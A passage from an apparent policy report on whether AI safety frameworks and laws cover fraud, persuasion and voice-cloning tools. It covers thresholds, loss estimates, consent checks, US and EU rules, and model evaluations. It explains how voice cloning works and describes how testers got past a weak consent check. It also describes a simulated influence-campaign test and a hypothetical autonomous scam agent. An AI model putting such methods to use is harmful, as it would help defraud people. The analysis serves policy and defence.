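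Rapport also seems to matter less in political persuasion than in a romance scam. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down in the debating experiments, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, but their feeling of being understood fell by only about 7. The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from the number of factual claims it could make. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and this may be the most important similarity between political persuasion and fraud.

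The case for two categories rests on harms, thresholds and remedies. The total loss from a scam is roughly

people contacted × share who pay × average payment,

while the effect of a campaign on average opinion is roughly

share of the population reached × change in each person × share of the change that lasts.

If a campaign held conversations like those in the debating experiments with 5% of voters, average agreement among all voters would rise by about 0.65 points at first and 0.1 points ten months later. The harm to a fraud victim, by contrast, is no smaller when most people ignore the message. A developer could set a fraud threshold in money lost or number of victims, but a persuasion threshold would need different units, specifying the size of the shift in opinion and when to measure it.

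Defenders of a single category can fairly reply that it may contain several thresholds, as Meta's does for cyber attacks and fraud. The category's name therefore matters less than whether fraud has its own threat model and threshold. Without those, combining fraud with propaganda is risky, because a developer that decides propaganda is best handled by society may drop fraud too, as OpenAI seems to have done.

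Splitting them also has a drawback, since some attacks could fall between the two categories and each team might expect the other to test for them.

### Deceiving an official, and other mixed cases

Suppose someone clones a minister's voice and phones a senior official at an electricity regulator to get an emergency order approved. As in the Arup fraud, the caller uses a false identity to get one person to perform a single act, and the official can uncover the deception by calling the minister back. But the harm falls on everyone who depends on the electricity supply, and the deception need not involve money. If the caller asked for a password instead, the call would be deception for access.

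Now suppose a company's AI system writes to the same official for months, in the company's own name, and gradually changes her view of the rules. This is persuasion, even with only one target. Calling back wouldn't help, because she already knows who is writing. The remedies would be disclosure of lobbying, advice from other experts and decisions by more than one person. The EU's reference to "high-stakes decision-makers" could cover both cases, but a developer would need a different test for each. One would measure whether an official follows verification procedures when a caller with a familiar voice is in a hurry, and the other whether hearing one-sided arguments for a long time changes an expert's judgement. The AISI experiments don't answer either question, because their participants were members of the public with little at stake.

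A false identity can also reach a large audience. If someone used a candidate's cloned voice to phone 50,000 voters and say that polling day had moved, each voter could later find out that the message was false. But the main harm would be to the election, and nobody could be sure whether the calls had changed the result. A developer could test for this attack the way it tests for voice scams, but would need to judge its severity as election interference.

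Whether money changes hands doesn't reliably separate fraud from persuasion either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), the share of people who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22% to 61% across five experimental conditions, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Someone who buys a book because an assistant praised it has been persuaded to spend money, but gets a real book from a real seller. The sale becomes fraud if the seller lies about who he is or never intends to send the book.

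## Can many small fraud losses count as catastrophic harm?

The average loss in complaints to the FBI in 2025 was $20,699. A loss that large can ruin a family, but safety frameworks and AI laws mostly deal with harms tens of thousands of times larger. Fraud can reach that scale only if a developer adds up the losses of many victims, and the rules differ on whether that total counts.

### How much harm is enough?

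OpenAI has the highest threshold. Its Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, which must mean at least $200 billion. The definition sets no time limit and doesn't require the damage to come from one event, so many small losses could be added together to reach the threshold.

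Other thresholds are far lower. xAI's 2025 framework sets its limit at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, used the same sum but required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries.

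OpenAI also uses California's $1 billion threshold in its Frontier Governance Framework. The financial threshold it chose for itself is at least 200 times higher.

Yearly fraud losses easily exceed $1 billion, but xAI's limit to weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism excludes them whatever their size.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Size is only one of the five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it:

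- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm above the threshold.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

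Criminals already use AI for fraud, so the threat is plausible. It is also measurable, though less clearly so. Researchers can count how many people click, comply or pay in an experiment. But different tests of persuasion rank the same models differently, and none of the phishing and voice experiments measured real losses.

Whether fraud is net new depends on how one describes it. Fraud was already large-scale before criminals had chatbots, with Americans reporting $4.2 billion in losses to the FBI in 2020. But one person running 10,000 romance scams at once for the price of the computing would be new in scale, cost and the kind of criminal who could do it. OpenAI's wording allows such an operation to count as net new.

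Fraud fails the last criterion most clearly. The losses build up over months or years, and many victims don't notice at first. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 people that they were victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them had not known. UK Finance reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened.

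Fraud might still count as irremediable when victims pay in cryptocurrency, but one person's loss is far too small to be severe by OpenAI's definition. Only the combined losses could be severe, and banks, police and online platforms can act while those losses are still growing.

Severity is the other criterion that fraud probably fails today, given the loss figures below. But the criteria leave a lot to judgement, and OpenAI based them partly on Meta's framework, which includes fraud.

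### One incident, and a model that steals

California's $1 billion threshold covers only losses "from a single incident". If each victim is a separate incident, ordinary fraud will always fall far short. Even if a whole criminal operation counts as one incident, it would have to steal about 22 times as much as the Hong Kong romance ring, or 40 times as much as the Arup fraud, to reach $1 billion. At the average loss reported by the FBI, it would need more than 48,000 victims.

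OpenAI copied the single-incident rule into its Frontier Governance Framework. The version of New York's law that passed in June 2025 didn't contain the rule. The governor signed the law that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's, so the rule probably applies in New York too.

California's law recognises that fraud could lead to catastrophe. It covers a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be one of several listed crimes if a human did it. Those crimes include "theft by false pretense", which means getting someone to hand over property by lying.

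This excludes the frauds that criminals commit today. Scam workers who use a chatbot to write messages are supervising it closely, so their thefts don't count, however much they steal. If somebody told an AI agent to make money, and it invented and ran an investment scam by itself, that would fit the description. Its thefts would also be easier to treat as a single incident, because one system would have committed them all for one goal.

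This part of the law sets the same condition for cyberattacks. It does not cover a criminal who directs a model through each step of a ransomware attack, just as it does not cover a scammer who directs a model through each message.

### How much do people lose?

The FBI's total for 2025 was $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before. It comes from complaints that victims file online, and analysts adjust the amounts and remove duplicates where they can. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports that year, with $15.9 billion in losses, about half of it to investment scams. The FTC gets reports from consumers and from other organisations, including the FBI's complaint centre, so adding the two totals would probably count some losses twice.

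British banks and card companies reported £1.28 billion in fraud losses in 2025, according to UK Finance, which represents them. Of this, £576.4 million was authorised push payment fraud, in which victims make the transfer themselves, as the Arup employee did. The totals include money that banks later recovered, but not failed attempts.

The FTC (2025) cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation. Total losses can't be estimated by multiplying reported losses by 20, because people who lose large sums may be more likely to report it than people who lose $50.

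Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, but the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion. Only 5% of their reports of lost money involved more than $100,000, yet these made up 68% of the reported total. The true total therefore depends heavily on how often people with very large losses don't report them, which nobody knows. For all ages, the FTC's upper estimate for 2024 was $195.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*.

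Two other estimates for the US in 2025 fall between the reported losses and that upper limit. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, scaled up the FBI's figures to allow for unreported crimes and got $148 billion (*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). Gallup surveyed more than 5,100 adults and got $68 billion (*Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025*, 2026). A survey avoids the problem of unreported crime, but only 6% of adults had been victims, so the sample probably contained about 300 of them, and a few very large losses could change the estimate considerably.

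International estimates are even less stable. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025) reports that 23% of 46,000 adults surveyed in 42 markets had lost money to scams within a year. Feedzai's *Global State of Scams Report 2025* (2025) puts the resulting estimate of worldwide losses at $442 billion. A year earlier, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024) had put them at $1.03 trillion. Losses are very unlikely to have fallen by more than half in one year, so most of the difference must come from the method or the sample.

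The Global Anti-Scam Alliance has since introduced stricter checks, and explains in *Measuring What Matters* that it wants the "most defensible" number, not the highest. UK Finance's report includes another worldwide estimate, £430 billion for 2025, from Nasdaq Verafin. Feedzai and Nasdaq Verafin both sell fraud detection, so they have an interest in large numbers.

### How many cases involve AI?

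In 2025, the first year for which the FBI recorded AI-related complaints, it counted 22,364, with losses of $893 million. These complaints accounted for 2.2% of the total and 4.3% of all losses.

This count could be too low or too high. It covers complaints that mention AI, so it misses the many victims who don't know that a scammer used it. But $632 million of the losses came from investment scams, and some of those victims may have mentioned AI only because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading product.

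The figures for business email compromise suggest that the FBI is missing much of the AI-enabled fraud. Losses in AI-related complaints came to $30 million in 2025, about 1% of all business email compromise losses, and Arup lost nearly that much in a single fraud.

The rise in total losses doesn't show how much AI contributes either. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21% to 33% a year afterwards. The pandemic and a boom in cryptocurrency probably explain some of the earlier growth, so the slowdown doesn't prove that AI has had no effect. But because losses grew faster before ChatGPT, the recent growth can't simply be attributed to AI.

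### A worked estimate

The total lost to fraud is not the harm that AI causes, because much of the fraud would have happened anyway. A rough estimate of the difference is

excess loss = total losses × share of losses in cases using AI × fraction of those losses that would not have happened without AI.

The last fraction can be calculated from uplift. If AI multiplies a scammer's takings by r, it accounts for 1 − 1/r of them. For example, AI accounts for half of the takings if it doubles them, and a quarter if it increases them by a third.

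The table shows four versions of the calculation. The 4.3% comes from the FBI's count, and the other shares and fractions are assumptions chosen to show the range.

| Version | Total losses | Share using AI | Fraction due to AI | Excess loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, low | $20.9 billion (FBI) | 4.3% | 10% | $0.09 billion |
| US, middle | $68 billion (Gallup) | 20% | 25% | $3.4 billion |
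| US, high | $148 billion (Consumer Federation of America) | 60% | 50% | $44 billion |
| World, high | $442 billion (Feedzai) | 60% | 50% | $133 billion |

The high estimate for the US is about 500 times the low one. The largest contributor to this gap is the share of cases using AI, which differs by a factor of 14 between the two estimates. Total losses differ by a factor of seven, and the fraction due to AI by a factor of five. Better data on how often scammers use AI would therefore narrow the range more than another survey of losses.

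The share and the fraction also depend on each other. If using ChatGPT to correct a scammer's grammar counts as using AI, the share may be close to 100%, since every insider Gressel and colleagues asked from late 2024 onwards used it daily. But correcting grammar may add little to what a scammer earns, so the fraction would be small. Counting only scams that a model runs by itself would give a lower share and a higher fraction. Combining the high share from the broad definition with the high fraction from the narrow one would exaggerate the harm.

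All four results fall short of OpenAI's $200 billion threshold. On the Consumer Federation of America's figure, US losses would fall short even if AI caused all of them. On Feedzai's worldwide figure, AI would have to be involved in every scam and increase scammers' takings by more than 80% to reach the threshold. This is the best reason to think that fraud currently fails OpenAI's severity criterion, though the criterion requires a plausible threat model, and a future system could do more than current ones.

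The $1 billion thresholds are much easier to reach. On Gallup's total, AI would need to account for only 1.5% of losses. California's threshold is easier still to reach, because a model only has to "materially contribute" to the damage, so the whole loss in a case could count, not just the excess. That would make $13.6 billion in the middle version. Only the single-incident rule and the requirement that the model act without supervision exclude fraud.

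All these figures are for AI in general, whereas a developer has to decide about one model. Suppose the middle estimate is right, criminals use a particular model for 30% of their AI-assisted fraud, and half of that fraud would continue with a rival model if this one were unavailable. The model's own contribution would be

$3.4 billion × 0.3 × 0.5 = $0.51 billion,

which is below even the lower threshold. The existence of good alternatives can therefore make every developer's contribution look modest, although together they add up to billions.

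### Arguments for leaving spread-out losses out

A developer might exclude fraud from catastrophic harm because society has time to respond to it. An engineered virus could kill thousands of people before anyone understood what was happening, but banks and police have a chance to adapt to a wave of scams. In Australia, for example, reported scam losses have fallen 29.7% since their peak of A$3.1 billion in 2022, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre, even though AI improved greatly in those years.

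The British figures are more mixed. Losses from fake invoices and impersonation of banks and the police were the lowest since 2020, and fraud by people posing as chief executives cost only £5.6 million. UK Finance credits prevention and customer education, and mentions checks that compare the name on an account with the intended recipient's. These checks help when someone diverts a payment, because the name won't match.

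These defences are much less useful when the victim intends to pay the scammer. Losses from investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams all reached record levels in 2025, and their total was 35% higher than the year before. Investors who trust a fake broker tend to ignore warnings, and their first payments are often too small to look unusual. AI also seems to help scammers most in long conversations, so the defences are weakest against the kind of fraud that AI could increase the most.

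Another reason for leaving fraud out is that victims can recover some of the money. UK Finance (2026) reports that British banks reimbursed 61% of losses from authorised push payment fraud in 2025. Reimbursement shifts the loss from the victim to the bank, and the criminal keeps the money. Freezing a transfer does prevent the loss. The FBI's recovery team froze 58% of the money in the cases where it intervened, but that $679 million was only about 3% of the losses reported that year.

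One could also question whether stolen money is "economic damage", since a scam moves wealth to the criminal, while a factory shutdown reduces what is produced. By this reasoning, the damage from fraud is less than the sum stolen, though it still includes the cost of defending against fraud, the time that criminals and their forced workers spend on it, and the effects on victims. The FBI referred 38 of the people it warned in 2025 to a specialist for suicide intervention. California avoids the question by counting any "loss of" property.

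### Arguments for adding them up

Ransomware losses are also spread over many victims. The FBI received 3,611 complaints about ransomware in 2025, from organisations that different groups had attacked at different times. Even the attack on Marks & Spencer, which cost the company an estimated £300 million in profit, fell well short of $1 billion. A strict single-incident rule therefore excludes most ransomware along with most fraud.

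OpenAI does not apply such a rule to cyberattacks. One reason it gives for its High cyber threshold is that a model might upset the balance between attackers and defenders by "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". That harm would accumulate across many attacks of kinds that already occur. If OpenAI counts a large increase in ordinary intrusions as a path to severe harm, it needs some other reason to exclude a large increase in ordinary scams.

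A single intrusion can occasionally do enormous damage, for example by shutting down a hospital or a power grid, and malicious software can spread from one victim to thousands. The damage from a scam is usually limited to the victim's savings. A developer that worries mainly about rare extreme events is therefore right to give more weight to intrusions, even if fraud costs more in a typical year.

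Most scams are independent of one another, but a new AI model can increase losses from many of them at once, because thousands of scammers can start using it within weeks. If it increased their takings by 10%, US losses would rise by $6.8 billion a year, based on Gallup's figure. No individual case would look unusual, so a rule applied to one incident at a time would miss the increase.

The common cause matters most with models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall them. Banks could still block payments and platforms could still remove accounts, so the harm would not be irremediable in OpenAI's sense. But banks and platforms would have to defend against the model for as long as people used it.

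Gradual defence also depends on noticing the increase early enough. The totals for 2025 came out during 2026, and an investment scam enters the British figures only once someone has confirmed the fraud. A model released in January could therefore affect thousands of people before the losses appeared in any national total. By then, criminals would also have adopted other models, and it would be very hard to work out how much each had contributed.

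These points favour measuring the harm from a model's misuse over a year and across all its victims, rather than one incident at a time. The same test would then apply to ransomware and scams. The developer would still need a baseline. Fraud losses are already growing by a quarter each year, so a 10% increase from one model could easily go unnoticed.

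## Do frontier AI rules cover voice-cloning and deepfake tools?

Frontier AI rules don't cover most voice-cloning and deepfake tools, even when fraudsters use them heavily. The rules select models by the computing power used to build them or by their general ability, and a voice-cloning model can be small and useless for anything else. The makers' own safeguards, American consumer and telephone law, and European labelling duties restrain these tools instead.

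### How voice cloning works

A typical voice-cloning system has an encoder and a speech generator. The encoder converts a short recording into a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that describes the speaker's voice. Developers train it on recordings of many people until clips of the same person produce similar lists and clips of different people produce different ones. The generator takes this list and a text and produces audio of that voice reading the text. Developers have already trained the generator on transcribed recordings of many different speakers, so it can copy a new voice without further training.

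Some systems feed the voice sample directly to the generator. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes a model that needs 15 seconds of speech. Voice Engine starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the result closely matches how the speaker would have read the text. OpenAI doesn't explain how the model represents the sample.

A scammer can also do the talking himself. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes software that changes a scammer's voice into someone else's as he speaks, and sometimes swaps his face as well.

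A speech generator needs far less computing power than a leading language model because it only has to pronounce words that someone or something else has chosen. That takes no knowledge of tax law or of how companies approve payments, so the model can be much smaller and trained on much less data.

### How far below the thresholds are speech models?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, meaning single calculations such as a multiplication. California's SB 53 starts at 10²⁶. A common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate for a given model:

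operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A unit of text is a word or part of a word, and a unit of speech can be a hundredth of a second of sound. The table applies the rule to two Meta models, the speech generator Voicebox (2023) and the language model Llama 3.1 (2024), and to a hypothetical speech model much larger than Voicebox.

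| Model | Parameters | Training data | Operations | Compared with 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox | 330 million | 60,000 hours of speech, ten times over | 4 × 10²⁰ | About 23,000 times lower |
| Invented speech model | 3 billion | 10 million hours of speech, once | 6 × 10²² | About 150 times lower |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion units of text | 4 × 10²⁵ | Almost 4 times higher |

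The estimate assumes ten passes through Voicebox's data. Even if that number is off by a factor of ten, Voicebox's training compute would still be thousands of times below the threshold. OpenAI has not published a compute figure for Voice Engine, but it calls it "a small model" in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024).

More computing power wouldn't necessarily bring a voice tool under these rules. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with fewer than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but only if the model is general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines exclude models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, and a tool that only reads text aloud is probably one of them. California's law likewise covers only models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

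Companies' own frameworks have a similar limit, because they apply to a developer's most capable models. Meta's fraud threshold could lead it to test a new Muse model for scams, but it has no effect on another company's voice-cloning service.

Frontier AI rules can cover voice generation when it is part of a large model. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, produced speech itself instead of passing text to a separate generator. A developer assessing such a model has to consider its voice generation along with its other capabilities, but the rules don't require this of a small company that sells equally good voice clones.

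### Who has to assess the whole system?

In a fully automated scam call, software transcribes what the victim says, a language model composes a reply, and a speech generator speaks it in the chosen voice. Legitimate products already combined models this way by 2024. According to OpenAI, the education company Age of Learning used Voice Engine with GPT-4 to talk to students in real time. Figueiredo and colleagues' experiment showed that a similar combination can get sensitive information out of people by phone.

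No frontier rule clearly requires anyone to assess the fraud risk of a large model combined with a voice-cloning tool. The developer of the large model comes closest to having such a duty. The EU Code of Practice calls for signatories to consider other software into which their models may foreseeably be integrated, and a speech generator is an obvious example. A signatory that tests for harmful manipulation should therefore consider what its model could do with a cloned voice. But these tests would cover fraud only if the signatory counts scams as harmful manipulation, which the Code neither clearly requires nor rules out.

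The voice company has no such duty, and testing its product alone wouldn't reveal much about scams. A speech generator reads out whatever text it gets, so its success in a scam depends largely on the model or person that writes the text. But the company may be able to see the text, and could refuse to read out an obvious scam.

The remaining party the rules could cover is whoever connects the voice tool to the language model. A criminal would ignore a requirement to assess risks. A legitimate business might comply, but under the Commission's guidelines it generally takes on a model developer's duties only if it modifies the model using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Connecting a voice to a language model requires no training, so it generally wouldn't trigger those duties.

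The answer is simpler when one company supplies both the conversational model and the cloned voice. OpenAI now lets approved customers use cloned voices in its conversational models, so it can test the two together. A human scammer may instead speak through voice-changing software, as the Hong Kong romance ring reportedly did on video calls. There may then be no large model for a frontier rule to cover.

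### Consent checks

The most direct way to prevent misuse of a voice-cloning service is to check that the speaker agreed to be cloned. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, tried six services with publicly available audio of an employee. It concluded in its announcement, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, that four lacked basic protection against unauthorised cloning.

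Brookman, who directs technology policy at Consumer Reports, reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked users to declare that they had the right to clone the voice, for example by ticking a box. Descript and Resemble AI made cloning harder by requiring the user to speak a particular phrase. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript asked for no identification beyond a name and an email address before letting people open an account and create a clone.

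Consumer Reports chose the six products to represent a range of practices, so the result doesn't show what share of the market is unprotected. It also tested whether cloning was possible, not how often criminals do it. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reported that the FTC had no specific data on such scams.

Companies can add a consent check that does very little to prevent unauthorized voice cloning. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared, describes a new test of Speechify. The service now displayed a script for the speaker to read, but it didn't check whether the recording matched, and users could skip the step by uploading an audio file. The testers then got the service to read out known scam scripts, including a tearful request for $5,000 in bail money from a supposed grandchild. They also cloned Joe Biden's voice from a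 speech. The complaint was written to persuade regulators, and Speechify may dispute its conclusions, but others can repeat the tests.

OpenAI has been more cautious. It developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and in March 2024 was still offering custom voices only to a small group of partners. The partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent, tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and not let individual users create voices of their own. OpenAI marked the audio with a hidden signal identifying it as OpenAI's and monitored use. It limited GPT-4o to preset voices, and The Decoder reported that a later set of speech models launched with the same limit.

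OpenAI has since opened cloning to more customers, subject to its approval. The speaker must record a set consent sentence, and the voice in the sample must match that recording. This is a much better check than a tick box. An attacker could try to defeat it by having another company's clone speak the sentence, but would then already have a copy of the voice.

OpenAI also lets any API customer create a new voice from a written description without a consent recording, though it forbids requests to imitate a named person. Many scammers don't need to imitate a particular person, because a victim who has never spoken to her bank's fraud department will accept any calm, professional voice. Consent checks therefore protect against fake relatives and executives much better than against fake bank staff or romantic partners.

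OpenAI also urged banks to stop using a customer's voice as a security check. A cloned voice that passes such a check defeats an automated system, so it works more like a stolen password than an ordinary scam. This use of voice cloning clearly counts as cyber offense, though the model behind it is far too small to fall under the frontier rules.

### American rules on calls and impersonation

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received automated calls that used a clone of Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. The following month the FCC, the US telephone regulator, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains that telemarketers therefore need a person's prior written consent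 to use them, even if a live agent controls the voice. According to Fortune (2024), people can sue for up to $1,500 per unwanted call.

The ruling does little against fraud. Fraudsters won't ask for written consent before they call, and victims can sue only callers they can find. The law mainly protects mobile phones and home lines, so it may not cover a call to a company's help desk, and it wouldn't cover a video conference like the one in the Arup fraud. It applies to callers, not to the companies that supply the voices.

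Courts have since weakened the FCC's authority over this law. Cooley's *McLaughlin Chiropractic* (2025) reports that, under a Supreme Court ruling, district courts no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretations. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) argues that companies still need consent because an AI voice is artificial under the law's own wording. That argument seems sound, but courts can still change what counts as consent. In February 2026 a federal appeals court decided that oral consent is enough, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC’s Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*. In October, AP's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported that the FCC was considering looser rules for political robocalls, including those with AI voices.

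The FTC's impersonation rule is aimed more directly at scams. It bans posing as a government body or a business, so it covers a caller who pretends to work for a bank but not one who pretends to be the victim's grandson. In 2024 the FTC proposed extending the ban to impersonation of individuals. It also asked whether to ban companies, such as AI platforms, from supplying tools that they know or have reason to know someone is using for harmful impersonation. That second ban would have made some voice-cloning companies responsible for how customers use their products.

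The FTC does not seem to have adopted either change. National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau as saying in January that there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules. In September the FTC (2026) did ask the public whether the rule should cover platforms' role in promoting impersonation scams, but promoting a scam is different from supplying the voice for it.

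Existing law may already cover some makers of voice-cloning and deepfake tools. The FTC can act against unfair business practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits elsewhere. Brookman compares voice cloning with QChex, a service the FTC successfully sued for letting customers print cheques on any bank account without verifying that the account was theirs. A company that clones any voice without checking whose it is seems to have made a similar mistake. The law would make it liable only for failing to take precautions that were worth their cost, not for every fraud committed with its tool.

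This theory depends on the FTC being willing and able to use it. The agency had 1,221 staff in 2025, down from 1,746 in 1979, and in most cases of this kind it can't impose a fine for a first violation. In December 2025 it also set aside its 2024 order in a related case, which had barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that could produce unlimited fake reviews.

Prosecutors can charge the fraudsters themselves under ordinary criminal law. WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland Police Briefings* (2026) reports federal charges against three men over an alleged $129 million scheme to impersonate executives with AI. That sum is about five times what Arup lost. The report also mentions a new Justice Department task force on voice-cloning fraud. Prosecution can deter criminals and sometimes recover money, but it starts after the loss.

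### The EU's labelling duties

The EU's labelling rules have no computing threshold, so they cover small voice models. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a form that software can detect, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, these duties began on 2 August 2026 for new systems, while generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

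The EU agreed to delay its rules on high-risk systems but left the timing of this part of the Act largely unchanged, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me*. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Relying on users to disclose fake audio won't stop scams, because a scammer has no reason to announce that his voice is fake. It is more useful for the provider to mark all the audio its service generates, because a phone company or video-conferencing program could then look for the mark and warn the listener. The mark would have to survive phone-call compression, and someone would have to build the detector into the tools people use. Even then, a missing mark wouldn't prove that a voice was real.

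Freely downloadable models are a bigger problem. Article 50 applies to open-source systems too, but a user who has the code can often remove the step that adds the mark. They can remove a consent check the same way. Claburn reports that the Consumer Reports study's author acknowledged that open-source cloning software complicates matters. A rule for commercial services can still keep out criminals who lack the skill or patience to run a model themselves, and raise costs for others.

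The EU regulates some deepfake tools by their purpose instead of their size. The law that delayed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent. The transition period for that ban ended on 2 December 2026. The EU has not passed a similar ban on tools for cloning a voice without consent.

### Do voice tools belong under frontier rules?

The best argument for leaving voice tools to consumer and telephone law is that frontier rules address a different problem. Developers test large models because a new one may have dangerous abilities that nobody planned. A voice-cloning company already knows that its product can clone voices. It needs to check consent and identify its customers, and a regulator can require both without a capability threshold. Lowering the computing threshold enough to include Voicebox would also cover very many harmless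 models, many from universities and small companies.

Supporters of broader frontier rules can reply that consumer law is applied to one company or one call at a time. It doesn't require anyone to find out how many more people a scammer could defraud by combining a new language model with a cloned voice. It also poorly fits deception used to gain access, because the deceived person is usually an employee and no consumer has paid anything.

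Both arguments are right about different parts of the problem. The company that makes the clone should check consent and identity, and consumer law is the natural place to require this, though American regulators currently show little interest in doing so. The developer of the large model should assess the combined system, because the conversation is the part that improves as language models do. It could do this without the voice company's help by connecting its model to a freely available speech generator, as a criminal would, and testing how the two perform together on the phone.

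## Which of these attacks do safety assessments test, and which go untested?

Developers test hacking much more thoroughly than deception. Their recent reports describe several hacking tests and sometimes a test of political manipulation, but Meta is unusual in testing whether its model could talk someone into clicking a link or installing software.

A capability test measures how well a model performs a harmful task when it cooperates, and a high score can lead to stronger safeguards. A refusal test measures only how often the model declines, so a model that refuses 99% of requests for scam messages may still write very good ones when it complies.

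### What recent model reports test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, reports four tests of cyber capability. All four concern software flaws, and none involves deceiving a person. In ExploitBench, the model must turn 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into working attacks, and it fully succeeded in 222 of 410 runs. In a similar test on the Firefox browser, it succeeded in 245 of 250. The other two tests use flaws in open-source programs, browsers and the Linux operating system.

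Anthropic also tested whether an automated attacker could get harmful help from Fable 5.1 despite its safeguards. The tasks covered ransomware, data theft, exploiting known flaws, remotely controlling hacked computers and self-replication, but not phishing.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published nine days after the system card, says the risk is "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain", because AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. It notes that many commentators focus instead on AI developing exploits at scale. If the report is right, the four tests measure a real danger but miss much of what attackers currently gain from AI.

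Anthropic does test manipulation, by putting the model in charge of a covert influence campaign on simulated social media. The simulation includes moderators and opponents, and one scenario is a campaign to suppress votes, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test. Anthropic uses a version of the model with little safety training, so that refusals don't hide its ability.

Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test uses simulated targets and appears saturated (so easy that it can't separate strong models). The threshold isn't in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. It probably belongs to the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, because that framework also covers the EU code, which requires tiers for manipulation.

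Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a slightly lower score than Mythos 5.1's on the same test. The November report on Fable 5.2 again has a section on malicious influence campaigns, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's detailed review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra led to much stronger measures. The company strengthened its protections and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a Critical rating, which is also about software flaws. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, another of the tests that Anthropic uses.

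The table sets these reports beside assessments from earlier sections.

| Model | Hacking | Deceiving a person for access or money | Changing opinions | What a high capability score can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Four exploit tests | No dedicated capability test; refusal tests cover the company's usage rules | Simulated influence campaign | Stricter cyber safeguards; a manipulation tier, but the result was inconclusive |
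| GPT-6 Astra | Exploit tests | Not required by the Preparedness Framework | Not required by the Preparedness Framework | Stronger cyber protections and limited access |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber threshold | No realistic scam | Studies with 10,101 people, including on finance | Safeguards for cyber or manipulation |
| Muse Spark | Hacking exercises | 852 scenarios with simulated victims | No threshold | Safeguards for hacking or scams |
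| DeepSeek V3 (downloadable) | No published framework by January 2026 | Simulated victims, in Meta's comparison | No published framework by January 2026 | Nothing |

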